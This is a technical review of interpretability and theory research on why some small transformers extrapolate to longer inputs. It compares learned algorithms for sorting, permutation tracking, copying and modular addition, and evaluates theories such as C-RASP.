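The two-stage models divide the work roughly by gap size. The first layer handles small gaps, and the second takes over as gaps grow. Lists of 16 seldom contain many small gaps. With the second attention layer switched off, two-stage models sorted hardly any random lists, but most still got every step right when the next number was exactly one larger. A minority lost accuracy even on those steps.

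As the gap grows, the first layer's attention also shifts away from the unsorted input toward the separator and the numbers already written, neither of which can be the next number.

To check that these patterns affect the answer, Gatmiry and colleagues intervened on 23 two-stage models trained on lists of 32 numbers from a range of 512. They forced one attention layer to look at a wrong number and recorded how often the model then wrote that number. For the first layer, they changed only the information that goes directly to the output, bypassing the second attention layer. Redirecting the second layer almost always changed the answer at medium and large gaps. Redirecting the first worked much less often at a gap of 10 and almost never at 20. At a gap of 1, either intervention could succeed, but the results varied widely between models. In about 20% of cases at this gap, each intervention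 worked on its own on the same input.

The division by gap size is only a tendency. In one test with a larger range of numbers, models without their second attention layer almost always found an immediate successor when the current number was above about 250, but hardly ever when it was small.

The first layer can also give the second an upper bound. For example, if a list contains 40, 44, 47 and 90 and the model has just written 40, the first layer might attend to 47. The second layer can then search only between 40 and 47 to find 44, without having to rank 44 correctly against every number up to 256.

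Gatmiry and colleagues tested this idea by fixing the current number at 250 and choosing which number the first layer attended to. The second layer usually attended most to a number between 250 and the chosen one. That number increased with the chosen one but leveled off at about 300. When the first layer divided its attention among several numbers, the second layer mostly followed the smallest of them, which suits sorting because the next number is always the smallest candidate.

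This evidence shows that the second layer uses the bound, but not how much the bound contributes to success on long lists. The pattern broke down when the chosen number was only slightly above 250, and such small gaps are usual in a crowded list. Gatmiry and colleagues therefore only hypothesize that the narrower search makes the second layer more accurate, mainly at intermediate lengths. At the longest lengths, the first layer's ability to handle small gaps probably matters more.

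The number of candidates a layer considers also separates the two groups. Gatmiry and colleagues counted how many tokens received more than 4% of the attention weight:

| Attention layer | At the training length | At 8 times the training length |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, single-stage model | 3.6 | 8.7 |
| First layer, two-stage model | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The second layer of two-stage models also started at about 1.5 candidates, but this number grew faster than in the first layer, reaching about 6 at 16 times the training length. This growth has a limited effect because most gaps in lists this long are small, and the first layer handles most of those.

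### Training on shorter and longer lists

If rare small gaps cause the failures, training on lists with more or fewer of them should change which models extrapolate. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 50 seeds at each of many list lengths from 4 to 64, always with numbers from 1 to 256, so longer lists contained more small gaps. Every two-stage model trained on lists of 16 or more was essentially perfect on lists of 256. Two-stage models trained on shorter lists varied widely, and none was perfect. Among models trained on lists of 4, those whose first layer attended more to the input at gaps of 1 were also more accurate on lists of 256, with a correlation of 0.77. To handle longer lists, a model therefore needs training data with enough close numbers as well as the two-stage algorithm.

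Longer training lists contain few large gaps between numbers. Every model failed abruptly once a gap exceeded some maximum size, and this maximum shrank as the training lists grew. Two-stage models usually handled larger gaps than single-stage ones. A model trained on lists of 64 numbers could therefore sort a block of consecutive numbers but fail on a list with one very wide gap, even if that list was no longer than those in training.

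### Choosing the algorithm through the initial weights

Changing the scale (standard deviation) of the random initial weights in one layer was enough to determine which algorithm nearly every run learned. In these experiments, models sorted lists of 16 from a range of 128 numbers, with 100 seeds per setting.

| Scale, first layer | Scale, second layer | Two-stage models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
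| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

Whether a model handles longer lists probably depends on how quickly each layer learns. A layer with larger initial weights receives larger initial gradients, so it develops useful structure sooner. If the first layer learns to sort before the second becomes involved, little error remains for training to correct, and the second layer stays unused. Consistent with this, the second attention layer of single-stage models almost never attends to the number the model is about to write. Gatmiry and colleagues did not track the two layers during training to confirm this explanation.

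Models steered in this way mostly extrapolated as expected for their type. When the second layer started too strong, it sometimes did more of the computation, and those models divided the gaps less clearly and did worse on long lists. Changing the scale of both layers together gave much less control. About half the seeds produced two-stage models at very small scales and almost none did at very large ones, while the share varied erratically in between.

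Problem size and model size also affected which algorithm a model learned. With numbers from 1 to 64, models from nearly all seeds learned the single-stage algorithm, while with numbers up to 512 most learned the two-stage one. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that a larger range makes neighboring values harder for a single layer to tell apart.

Larger embeddings, the vectors that represent each token, had the opposite effect. With 32 numbers per vector, every seed that learned the task was two-stage, and with 80 none was. The split was even at about 61. A wider model has more room to keep the tokens distinct, so one layer can fit the training lists more easily. In this setting, extra width therefore made a run less likely to extrapolate. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar temporary dip when they widened their counting models.

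The split also appears in deeper models. Among 50 four-layer models with equal initial scales, each needed two, three or all four attention layers. Halving the initial scale of the last three layers led 14 of the 50 to work with only the first attention layer. Those 14 failed on longer lists, and all the others succeeded.

An extra training task can have a similar effect. In *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, Awasthi and Gupta (2023) alternated training between sorting and a simpler task based on finding a number's successor. With repeated numbers added to 10% of the training lists, their two-layer model reached 92.6% accuracy on lists of 100 numbers. Accuracy was very different with other helper tasks. Gatmiry and colleagues note that the computation in this model resembles their own two-stage algorithm.

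### Minimum-finding reverses the result

Sorting starts with finding the smallest number in the list, which one attention layer can also do. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same two-layer architecture on lists of 16 numbers from 1 to 4,096, this time allowing repeats. Depending on the seed, the trained model again either left the second attention layer unused or relied on it. On longer lists, however, the models that didn't use the second layer did better.

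Each group had its own weakness. The two-stage models lost accuracy when many values were close to the minimum, while the single-stage models had more trouble with repeated numbers. Repeats are hard because the weights of identical tokens add up. If the minimum has score a₁ and there are n copies of the second-smallest number with score a₂, the minimum gets more weight than all the copies together only if

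a₁ − a₂ > ln n

The required margin is 2.3 for ten copies and 4.6 for a hundred. An extra layer may help a model to produce such margins.

At moderate lengths, crowding near the minimum matters more than repeats. By a rough calculation, a list of 16 has on average about 0.04 other values within 10 above the minimum, while a list of 1,024 has about 2.5. Repeats also become more common, but the second-smallest number in the longer list has on average only about a quarter of an extra copy. As lists grow, the inputs on which the two-stage models fail therefore become common first. Gatmiry and colleagues did not analyze the internals of these models in the same depth, so it remains unexplained why the second layer helps with crowded numbers in sorting but hurts in minimum-finding.

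The third task was greedy coin denomination, in which the input is a set of coin values and an amount. The model repeatedly subtracts the largest coin that fits and writes down what remains. With coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 and an amount of 67, the correct output is 42, 17, 7, 2, 1, 0. Many models depended partly on the second attention layer, so they did not fall into two clean groups. As in sorting, models that depended more on this layer tended to be more accurate on larger sets of coins, but the relationship was weaker.

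### Does the simpler solution generalize better?

In the three tasks, simple solutions do not consistently hold up better on new inputs, although many researchers expect them to and also expect neural networks to prefer them. If using one attention layer counts as simpler than using two, the simpler solution extrapolates worse in sorting and better in minimum-finding. Gatmiry and colleagues conclude that simplicity alone does not predict out-of-distribution behavior.

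Part of the difficulty is that simplicity has several meanings. A single-stage sorting model uses fewer layers than a two-stage model, but its later networks have to pick the answer out of a mixture of three or four candidates. A two-stage model passes on a cleaner result. We therefore can't tell from the number of layers alone which model has the shorter full description.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, define simplicity by the number of bits needed to describe a model. An ideal learner in their account minimizes

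total cost = L + N · D

where L is the length of the model's description, N is here the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each correct answer because the model's predictions are imperfect. Suppose that a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and costs 0.1 extra bits per example, while a reliable rule takes 1,000 bits and costs nothing extra. The shortcut is cheaper up to 9,000 examples, and the rule is cheaper beyond that.

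On this account, a preference for simplicity can hurt or help. With little data, it favors shortcuts. With a lot of data, it delays the learner from adopting an even more complex solution that exploits unreliable details of the training set. Marty and colleagues tested these predictions on images of handwritten digits with colors and watermarks that were informative in some settings but not others, and found that networks moved between solutions in the predicted order.

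The account is harder to apply to sorting. Both algorithms fit the training lists almost perfectly, so D is close to zero for each, and the ideal learner should choose the one with the shorter description unless the data contain enough crowded lists to distinguish them. Its choice should also be the same for every seed, because it involves no randomness. But 26% of runs became two-stage at equal scales, and 100% did after a small change to one layer. These results depend on the path of training, which the calculation leaves out.

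In another experiment, the model with the simpler solution also did worse on unfamiliar lists. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained one-layer models with two attention heads on lists of 10 numbers from 0 to 50. They measured complexity with the local learning coefficient, which estimates how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low and is lower for simpler solutions. One model was trained on ordinary random lists, with an average gap of about 4.7, and the other on lists with an average gap of about 2.2. The second model ended with the lower coefficient, but its loss on the first model's kind of list was considerably larger than the first model's loss on lists unfamiliar to it. Since the coefficient depends on each model's training data, the two values are not strictly comparable. The experiment also tested only new gaps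 at a fixed length, not longer lists.

In other cases the simpler solution does extrapolate better. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained models on pairs drawn from four operations, such as adding 5 or subtracting 8. For 14 of the 16 ordered pairs, the training answer was the result of applying both operations. For "subtract 2, subtract 8", it was x − 6 instead of x − 10. They withheld the reverse pair, "subtract 8, subtract 2", from training.

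Models with small initial weights correctly answered x − 10 on the withheld pair, which requires learning only the four operations and combining them. Models with larger initial weights answered x − 6, treating the two orders as the same, which requires ten separate mappings, one for each pair regardless of order. Models with still larger weights memorized and made errors even on familiar pairs. For each seed, Zhang and colleagues reported the best accuracy over nine learning rates, so the boundary between these outcomes may be less sharp in ordinary training. By their measures, the small-weight solution is also simpler.

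The sorting results are even harder to describe in terms of simplicity when the models have more heads. Every two-layer model of standard size with two heads per layer was single-stage and extrapolated. A one-layer model also extrapolated with two heads but failed with one. All heads in these small models were necessary, so a second head may perform some of the computation that a second layer performs in the one-head models. The single-stage label therefore predicts failure only in models with one head per layer, which Gatmiry and colleagues chose because they are easier to analyze. A more consistent predictor of extrapolation is which inputs a learned algorithm gets wrong and whether those inputs become more common as the lists grow.

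## Do rival solutions also appear in state tracking and copying?

Language models trained to track the order of a few objects learn one of two algorithms, and changing only the order of the training examples can change which one a model learns. One algorithm works on longer inputs than the other, but the gap is much smaller than between the two sorting algorithms that Gatmiry and colleagues found. On a simple copying task, the range of sequence lengths in the training data largely determines whether a model learns a general method or a shortcut.

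### Reordering three objects

State tracking means working out the current state of something after a series of changes, such as the position on a chessboard after a list of moves. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studies it with permutations, which are reorderings of a fixed set of objects. The model reads a sequence of permutations and has to give the current order after each one.

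Three objects can be rearranged by six permutations, including one that changes nothing. Suppose the objects start in the order ABC, X swaps the first two places, and Y swaps the last two. Applying X gives BAC, and then applying Y gives BCA.

Any permutation can be made by a series of swaps. Different series can produce the same permutation, but their lengths are either all odd or all even, which is called the permutation's parity. Starting from ABC, an odd number of swaps always gives BAC, ACB or CBA, and an even number gives ABC, BCA or CAB. The parity of a sequence of permutations depends only on how many of them are odd, not on where they occur.

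Li and colleagues also used five objects, which can be ordered in 120 ways. Many other state-tracking problems, such as evaluating logical expressions, can be rewritten as five-object permutation problems, so results on this small task could matter more widely.

### Combining pairs, or counting swaps first

A person would probably apply the permutations one at a time. A transformer could do the same with one layer per permutation, but it would need about 100 layers for a sequence of 100. Pythia-160M, the open language model that Li and colleagues used for most of their experiments, has 12 layers. They found no evidence of this step-by-step method in any model.

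One group of models instead behaved as if they combined neighboring permutations in pairs, then combined the pairs, and so on. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm because it relies on being able to group the permutations in any way without changing the result, as long as their order stays the same. For the eight permutations X, Y, Y, X, X, Y, X, Y, it needs three layers. "Rotate left" here means turning ABC into BCA, and "rotate right" means turning it into CAB.

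| Stage | Combined permutations |
|---|---|
| Input | X, Y, Y, X, X, Y, X, Y |
| After layer 1 | rotate left, rotate right, rotate left, rotate left |
| After layer 2 | no change, rotate right |
| After layer 3 | rotate right |

The final order is therefore CAB, the same answer as applying the eight swaps one by one. Each layer doubles the number of permutations covered, so three layers are enough for 8 permutations and seven for up to 128. In the third layer, the last position attends to the fourth position, which already holds the combined effect of the first four permutations, and adds that of the last four. Every position does the same for the permutations up to that point, so the model can give an order after each one.

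The other group of models first computed the parity of the whole sequence, which a transformer can do in a few layers however long the sequence is. In the example, all eight permutations are swaps, so the parity is even and the answer must be ABC, BCA or CAB. The later layers determine which of the three it is, again by combining pairs. Li and colleagues call this the parity-associative algorithm. With five objects, parity only narrows the answer from 120 possible orders to 60, so the later layers have many more to choose from.

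### What the experiments on the internals found

Li and colleagues used activation patching to distinguish the two algorithms. They changed only the first permutation of a sequence, inserted vectors from the original run at the first few positions of one layer, and checked whether this restored the original answer.

In the example with eight permutations, the associative algorithm should carry information about the first permutation from position 1 to position 2 after one layer, position 4 after two and position 8 after three. The researcher would then have to replace 1, 2, 4 and then 8 positions to restore the answer. Some of the trained models showed this doubling pattern. In the others, replacing vectors in the middle layers recovered part of the original answer but gave it the wrong parity. Both groups showed the doubling pattern when the original and changed sequences had the same parity.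 When the parities differed, the results showed that the second group had worked out the parity at all positions roughly at once, in about layers 3 to 5.

Linear probes always put a model in the same group as patching did. In the second group, a probe could read the parity of the final order from an early layer. In a three-object model of this group, a probe at about the second layer gave the correct order a probability of one third, as expected if the model had computed only the parity by then. In the models with the doubling pattern, a probe could read the parity only at the last layer or not at all.

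The groups also differed in attention. Li and colleagues measured how consistently each head attended more to odd permutations than to even ones, a pattern useful for counting swaps. In the parity-associative model for three objects, the most consistent head did so at 90% of the sequence lengths they tested, while no head in the associative model exceeded about 3%.

The two algorithms also led to different mistakes during training. Parity-associative models first learned to predict parity correctly along the whole sequence and only later learned the exact order. Associative models improved on both at the same time, converged faster and tended to reach a lower loss.

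The agreement between these methods makes it likely that the two groups compute the answer differently, but it doesn't show that any model follows either algorithm exactly. Li and colleagues describe their patterns as necessary but not sufficient evidence and expect the models' computations to be more complicated. They don't specify how parity-associative models combine the information that remains after parity, but they suspect a brittle method that may rely partly on memorization.

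### Data order, model family and earlier training

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 permutations and trained on 90% of them. They trained GPT-2 models and Pythia models in several sizes, starting from either pretrained or random weights, with up to 12 data orders. With so many runs to classify, they compared each model's accuracy on parity with its accuracy on the exact order after 10,000 training steps, instead of repeating the patching and probing on every model.

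| Weights before training on permutations | GPT-2 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ordinary text | Roughly an even split | Mostly associative |
| Random | Roughly an even split | Mostly parity-associative |
| Random, then trained on topic-based sequences | Associative | Associative |
| Random, then trained on parity | Parity-associative | Parity-associative |

Model size had little effect, unlike in the sorting experiments, where wider models were less likely to learn the algorithm that extrapolates. Both algorithms also appeared among runs that differed only in the order of the training data. Zhou and colleagues had shown with their grid of addition runs that data order alone can change accuracy on long sums. In the permutation experiments, it also changed the internal pattern that patching revealed.

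The last two rows of the table show attempts to steer which algorithm models learn. The topic-based sequences consisted only of the six symbols for three-object permutations. Each document was a mixture of four topics, and each topic made some symbols more frequent than others. Models that first learned to predict the next symbol in these documents always learned the associative algorithm afterwards. This held for two different sets of topics. Predicting symbols in random sequences didn't change the share of models that learned each algorithm, so the effect depends on structure in the sequences and not just on practice at predicting the next symbol.

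Training first on the parity of each sequence had the opposite effect and even switched pretrained Pythia models from the associative algorithm to the parity-associative one. Adding a loss term that made an early layer encode parity also led models to the parity-associative algorithm. Training on sequences of gradually increasing length made no clear difference, as two of five GPT-2 runs learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one. A preliminary task can therefore determine the algorithm if it teaches or discourages a particular intermediate step. It is less clear why ordinary pretraining pushed Pythia models toward the associative algorithm but left GPT-2 models evenly split.

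### Neither algorithm extrapolates far

Associative and parity-associative models were both almost perfect up to a length close to the 100 permutations of the training sequences, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. Associative models generally stayed accurate for longer. In parity-associative models, parity remained correct at lengths where the exact order was already wrong, so the later stage that fills in the rest of the order failed first. In associative models, parity and exact order failed at the same length.

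The five runs with gradually increasing lengths show the difference more clearly. After training on the first 25 permutations of each sequence, all five models were perfect at that length, but only the associative models, not the parity-associative ones, could also handle 50. Some sorting models generalized much further, to lists 16 times as long as those in training.

With one doubling per layer, an ideal version of the associative algorithm could cover 4,096 permutations in 12 layers, so a lack of layers doesn't explain the failure just past 100. A more likely reason is that training never required the eighth doubling, which joins blocks 128 positions apart, because a sequence of 100 needs only seven. Position encodings could also contribute, since GPT-2 models that start from random weights have untrained vectors for positions beyond the training length. Li and colleagues did not test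 these explanations.

### Two ways to copy a token

In the copying task of Kawata and colleagues, every training sequence has as much filler before the first trigger token as between the two triggers. An induction head copies the token that followed the first trigger, while the shortcut copies the token in the middle of the sequence.

With three filler tokens before the first trigger and three after the answer, the first trigger is at position 4, the answer at position 5 and the second trigger at position 9. A model can learn to copy from position 5 whenever the sequence ends at position 9. If a test sequence has one filler token before the first trigger and five after the answer, it still ends at position 9, but the answer is now at position 3. The shortcut then copies a filler token from position 5, while the induction head still copies the answer.

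Kawata and colleagues asked how varied the filler lengths must be for a model to learn the induction head. Their measure of diversity, the max-sum ratio, is

R = max_ℓ (q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ / ℓ)

where ℓ is a filler length and q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with that length. A lower ratio means more diversity. If all the sequences have the same length, R is 1. If lengths from 3 to 8 are equally common, R is (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8), or about 0.27.

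The ratio R compares the strength of the two solutions early in training. A sequence with filler length 3 strengthens a positional link from position 9 to position 5, and one with filler length 4 strengthens a different positional link, from position 11 to position 6. Both also strengthen the same content link, from a trigger to any token that directly follows an identical trigger. Each contribution is roughly proportional to 1/ℓ, because a model that starts by attending equally to all tokens gives each token less weight in a longer sequence. R is therefore the strength of the strongest positional link divided by the strength of the content link, which adds up over all lengths.

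If several tokens can be triggers, each sequence strengthens the content link for only one of them, while the positional links remain as strong as before. More triggers therefore require more diverse lengths.

Adding more lengths can be an inefficient way to lower the ratio. Equally common lengths starting at 1 have to run up to 83 to bring R down to 0.2, but equally common lengths from 5 to 12 give about the same value. Because the computation attention needs grows with the square of the sequence length, Kawata and colleagues also worked out which mixture needs the least. With 1/N as the threshold for N different triggers, this mixture uses lengths 1 to N with probabilities proportional to length. For four triggers, lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 would make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data, which gives each length the same q_ℓ/ℓ.

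### What Kawata and colleagues proved and what they tested

Their theorem gives two thresholds for R, both of order 1/N. Below the lower one, the trained model copies correctly for every combination of filler lengths that fits within its maximum sequence length. Above the upper one, it fails on some of these combinations. The theorem doesn't give the constants, so it predicts how the transition moves as the number of triggers grows but not where it occurs for a particular model. A second theorem gives a similar result for a large but finite number of training examples.

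The proof concerns a single-layer transformer whose two weight matrices start at zero and each receive one large training step. The input at each position also includes the previous token, which an ordinary transformer would have to retrieve in an earlier layer. These simplifications remove almost all the randomness that the seed controls. With unlimited data, the outcome depends only on the mixture of lengths and the training settings. The theorem can therefore explain why two datasets lead to different algorithms, but not why two ordinary runs on the same data learn different ones.

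Kawata and colleagues first tested the prediction on the same simplified model, with 8,192 training examples and filler lengths from ranges between 3 and 15. Accuracy on sequences with two unequal stretches of filler rose as the range widened, and models needed wider ranges when there were more triggers. When the model was wrong, it often made one of the two errors the theory predicts, copying either the token in the middle of the sequence or the token at the position where the answer appears in the shortest training sequences. Both errors became rarer as the lengths varied more.

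They then trained a three-layer transformer in the usual way, updating all its weights together over many steps. Greater diversity again improved accuracy and reduced positional errors, but the transition was less sharp. They stopped each run once its accuracy on familiar sequences passed 90%, so this experiment doesn't show whether longer training would have changed the result, as it did in the grammar tasks.

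In these tests, total sequence length stayed within the training range, and only the position of the first trigger was new. The theorem covers longer sequences, but the experiments support it only for new arrangements at familiar lengths. Varying filler lengths is one way to improve copying, and Cai and colleagues used another when they extended it to longer strings by adding a related task.

### Could two circuits be the same algorithm?

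The copying model's errors show directly that it uses position, but the evidence that the two permutation algorithms differ depends more on interpreting the models' internals. A skeptic could object that two circuits, the sets of components that carry out a computation, may look different but implement versions of the same algorithm. Researchers have disagreed about this in modular addition, the task in the original grokking experiment.

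In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59 and described two algorithms. Both place the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. To compute 10 + 3, the Clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, the position of 1.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers on the circle. For every pair that adds up to 1 modulo 12, such as 10 and 3, 0 and 1, or 6 and 7, this point lies on the same line through the center. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only needs to find the line closest to the point, like finding the right slice of a pizza. This fails when the numbers are opposite each other. For both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, the midpoint is the center, although the answers are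 8 and 10. A network that uses this method should therefore be less certain when the two numbers are far apart on the circle.

Zhong and colleagues looked for this weakness in a transformer with a fixed attention pattern that gave every token equal weight and in one with ordinary attention. In the first model, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers, as in the Pizza algorithm. When they isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this model's outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. The ordinary model's scores did not show this dependence, which is consistent with the Clock algorithm. The Pizza model used several circles with different spacings, which compensated for the weak points. It got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

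When Zhong and colleagues mixed the two types of attention in different proportions, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock over a narrow range, and wider networks needed more ordinary attention to switch. Their main comparison includes only the one-layer transformers that arranged the numbers in circles, about 34% of the total.

*On the geometry and topology of representations*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), disputes the distinction between Clock and Pizza. It covers 703 trained networks for each of four architectures and two of the models Zhong and colleagues released. The analysis groups all neurons that use the same circle spacing instead of examining them one by one. In the released Clock model, the inputs to such a group formed the same flat disc as in the Pizza model, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. Two dimensions accounted for more than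 99% of the variation in both models. The Clock model's neurons also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had regarded as the distinguishing feature of the Pizza model.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both kinds of network use essentially the same algorithm and that the Clock circuit does not arise naturally in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already argued for a single abstract algorithm across architectures. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) had criticized Zhong and colleagues for analyzing the model with fixed attention by running through every possible input, a method that is not feasible for larger problems and gives little insight into how the network works.

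The reanalysis still found differences between the two kinds of transformer. On its main measure, which compares where neurons respond most strongly, they were 0.03 apart, while the most dissimilar pair of architectures was 0.29 apart. With so many networks, even the small difference was statistically significant. Zhong and colleagues had introduced another measure, which compares how the output responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. On that measure, the distance was 0.78, against a maximum of 1.35. Some neurons in the ordinary transformers also partly encoded the sum itself, as the Clock algorithm requires. So whether the two kinds of network use the same algorithm depends partly on how much variation one allows within an algorithm. The evidence that they are closely related is strong, but it comes only from modular addition.

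### Testing the difference on new inputs

A reanalysis could also find that the two permutation algorithms are more alike than they seem, since both combine neighboring permutations in pairs. The models would still fail at the same lengths, and some would still get the parity right when the order is wrong. In the copying task, moving the first trigger distinguishes content matching from the positional shortcut without examining the attention weights. The better sorting models likewise remain accurate on lists of 256 numbers, however their internals are described.

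Modular addition offers no comparable test. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of numbers, and the networks that Zhong and colleagues classified as Clock or Pizza all reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs. The inputs can't be made longer to see whether one kind succeeds where the other fails, so the dispute is entirely about how to describe the internal computation.

A difference in behavior does not prove that two models learned different algorithms. Two models could both combine permutations in pairs and still fail at different lengths because one does so less precisely. The attention heads that Zhu and Chiang studied similarly failed on long rows even though their weights were close to the general rule. Tests on new inputs show whether a difference between runs matters outside the training distribution, but explaining the difference requires experiments on the models' internals. For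 permutations, the two kinds of evidence mostly agree, since models with the doubling pattern in their patching results generally extrapolated further. The labels behind the shares in the table are less independent of behavior, because Li and colleagues assigned them from the models' accuracy at different lengths.

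## Can theory predict which tasks will extrapolate, and how reliably?

Theory can often identify tasks on which transformers will fail at longer inputs, but it cannot yet predict how many training runs will succeed on the other tasks. There may be weights that solve a task at every length even though training almost never finds them. Most theories cover only whether such weights exist, so they make the same prediction for every seed.

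### Programs that work at every length

In 2023, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues proposed the RASP-L conjecture, which states that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs on a task if a short RASP-L program solves it at every length. RASP-L is a small programming language whose operations correspond to steps that a decoder-only transformer can perform. Index hints, which the same group introduced, fit the conjecture because the program then needs no calculation with positions. The conjecture is hard to refute with a single failed run because it describes a tendency and leaves "short" undefined.

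Another language, C-RASP, is exact enough to support theorems. A C-RASP program keeps some counts and some true-or-false values at each position. It can move information between positions only by counting how many positions up to i satisfy a condition B:

C(i) = #[ j ≤ i : B(j) ]

The program can then compare counts and use the result as the condition for another count. An attention head that weights all positions so far equally comes close to counting, since it returns the fraction of them that satisfy B.

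A C-RASP program can compute MAJORITY, the task of deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros. For 1 0 1 1 0, the program counts three ones and two zeros at the last position and compares them, which works at any length. Checking whether brackets are balanced takes two rounds. The program first marks every position where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far, then checks that there are no marks and that the totals are equal.

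Parity cannot be expressed in C-RASP. Its answer changes with every additional 1, while the answer to a comparison such as "more than three 1s" changes only once as the number of 1s grows.

In 2024, Huang and colleagues connected C-RASP to length generalization. According to Altabaa and colleagues' summary, an idealized learner that always picks the simplest transformer fitting all inputs up to some length will generalize to longer inputs on C-RASP tasks. Like the ideal learner of Marty and colleagues, this one doesn't depend on a random seed, so the theorem doesn't show how often gradient descent would find the same solution.

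### Two patterns that differ in one block

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) identifies exactly which regular languages belong to C-RASP. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize while reading one symbol at a time. In the paper's experiments, a transformer has to output the machine's state after each symbol.

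Two of their languages look almost the same. The first contains all strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa, and the second all strings built from ab and aabb. Only the first is in C-RASP, and transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols extrapolated very differently on the two.

Counting shows where they differ. Let the balance be the number of a's so far minus the number of b's. In the first language, the balance is 1 in the middle of ab, and it goes −1, −2, −1, 0 during bbaa. Only the two positions with balance −1 are ambiguous, because the next symbol must be b at the first and a at the second. Each finished bbaa block adds two positions at −1 and one at −2, so the number of positions at −1 minus twice the number at −2 is 1 at the first ambiguous position and 0 at the second, however long the string is.

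The same method fails in the second language. After abaab, the next symbol must be b, but after aabba it can be either a or b. The balances are 1, 0, 1, 2, 1 for the first string and 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 for the second. Each balance occurs equally often in both strings, so counting them cannot tell the strings apart. The theory also shows that no more elaborate C-RASP program would work.

Yang and colleagues' decision procedure generalizes this kind of reasoning. It looks for a counter that separates some of the machine's states, then for another that separates what remains, and repeats this until nothing is left to separate or no further counter helps. The language is in C-RASP if the procedure separates everything, and otherwise it is not. The procedure's running time is polynomial in the size of a table listing all the effects a string can have on the machine.

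Yang and colleagues tested the predictions on 125 languages. They trained GPT-2-style models without position encodings on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. The models stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths on languages in C-RASP, but on the others their accuracy usually collapsed soon after length 50. This split persisted with ten times as much data, and on a set of 50 more complex languages with training strings of up to 200 symbols.

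How the models were selected affects what these results show. For each language, the researchers tried 54 combinations of model size and learning rate. Among those with perfect in-distribution accuracy, they kept the one that was most accurate on the longest test strings. They then trained it from as many as 1,000 random initializations, until five runs were perfect in distribution. The main results come from the best of these five runs.

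This selection makes the failures more convincing, since even favorably chosen models did not extrapolate on languages outside C-RASP. The successes are evidence that training can find a general solution, but they don't show how often it does. A language whose first five runs all fitted the training lengths counts the same as one that needed 900 attempts. Yang and colleagues also averaged the five runs for each language and found the same separation, but the spread they report for these averages is between languages, not between seeds.

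The predictions also depend on how the input is formatted. C-RASP cannot express whether a string ends in b, but a model can answer by reading the last symbol. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues put a separator after every symbol and had the model predict the state at the separator, so that information about even the latest symbol had to pass through attention. They also left out position encodings, and models that use them would need a different version of the theory.

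An earlier study by Li and Cotterell suggested that transformers generalize only on a smaller class of regular languages. Yang and colleagues suspect the disagreement arose because that study included only three languages that are in C-RASP but outside the smaller class. It also had models classify whole strings instead of tracking states.

### Seven theories on the same tasks

Altabaa and colleagues compared C-RASP with six other theories. They classified the same set of tasks as easy or hard under each theory, writing their own proofs where the literature had none. They then trained transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them up to size 256. The table shows how many of the 16 tasks with comparable results each theory predicted correctly.

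| Theory | What it assumes about a transformer | Correct predictions on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each attention head picks one earlier position | 10 of 16 |
| AC⁰ | A circuit of fixed depth with AND, OR and NOT gates | 8 of 16 |
| TC⁰ | The same, with gates that compare sums to a threshold | 8 of 16 |
| C-RASP | Counting over earlier positions | 13 of 16 |
| MPC | Machines that exchange limited messages but compute without limit | 8 of 16 |
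| BAPO | Limited information passes from earlier to later parts of the input | 8 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | Tasks are hard to learn if many single-bit changes alter the answer | 5 of 6 |

The sensitivity theory has a smaller total because it applies only to tasks with true-or-false inputs and outputs. The models solved 6 of the 16 tasks at the longer lengths, so always predicting failure would have been right on 10. Of the theories that cover all 16 tasks, only C-RASP did better. Altabaa and colleagues observe that predictions of failure were more reliable than predictions of success. A prediction that a task is "easy" often rests on weights constructed by hand, which training may never find.

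C-RASP's predictions were wrong on three tasks. It predicted success on brackets of limited nesting depth, with one or with two bracket types, but all the models failed. It also predicted failure on the search that an induction head carries out, but some models extrapolated. C-RASP can count symbols, but it has no operation for looking up content that depends on the current token. Altabaa and colleagues prove that, because of this limitation, the size of a C-RASP program for one family of lookup tasks has to grow almost exponentially with a number m that sets the task's difficulty, while one ordinary attention head needs only a width proportional to m.

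The success criterion was generous because a task counted as solved if just one run scored at least 90% normalized accuracy at every test size. Each version of a task had 135 runs, covering three model sizes, nine position encodings and five seeds. On tasks with two equally likely answers, 90% normalized accuracy corresponds to 95% raw accuracy.

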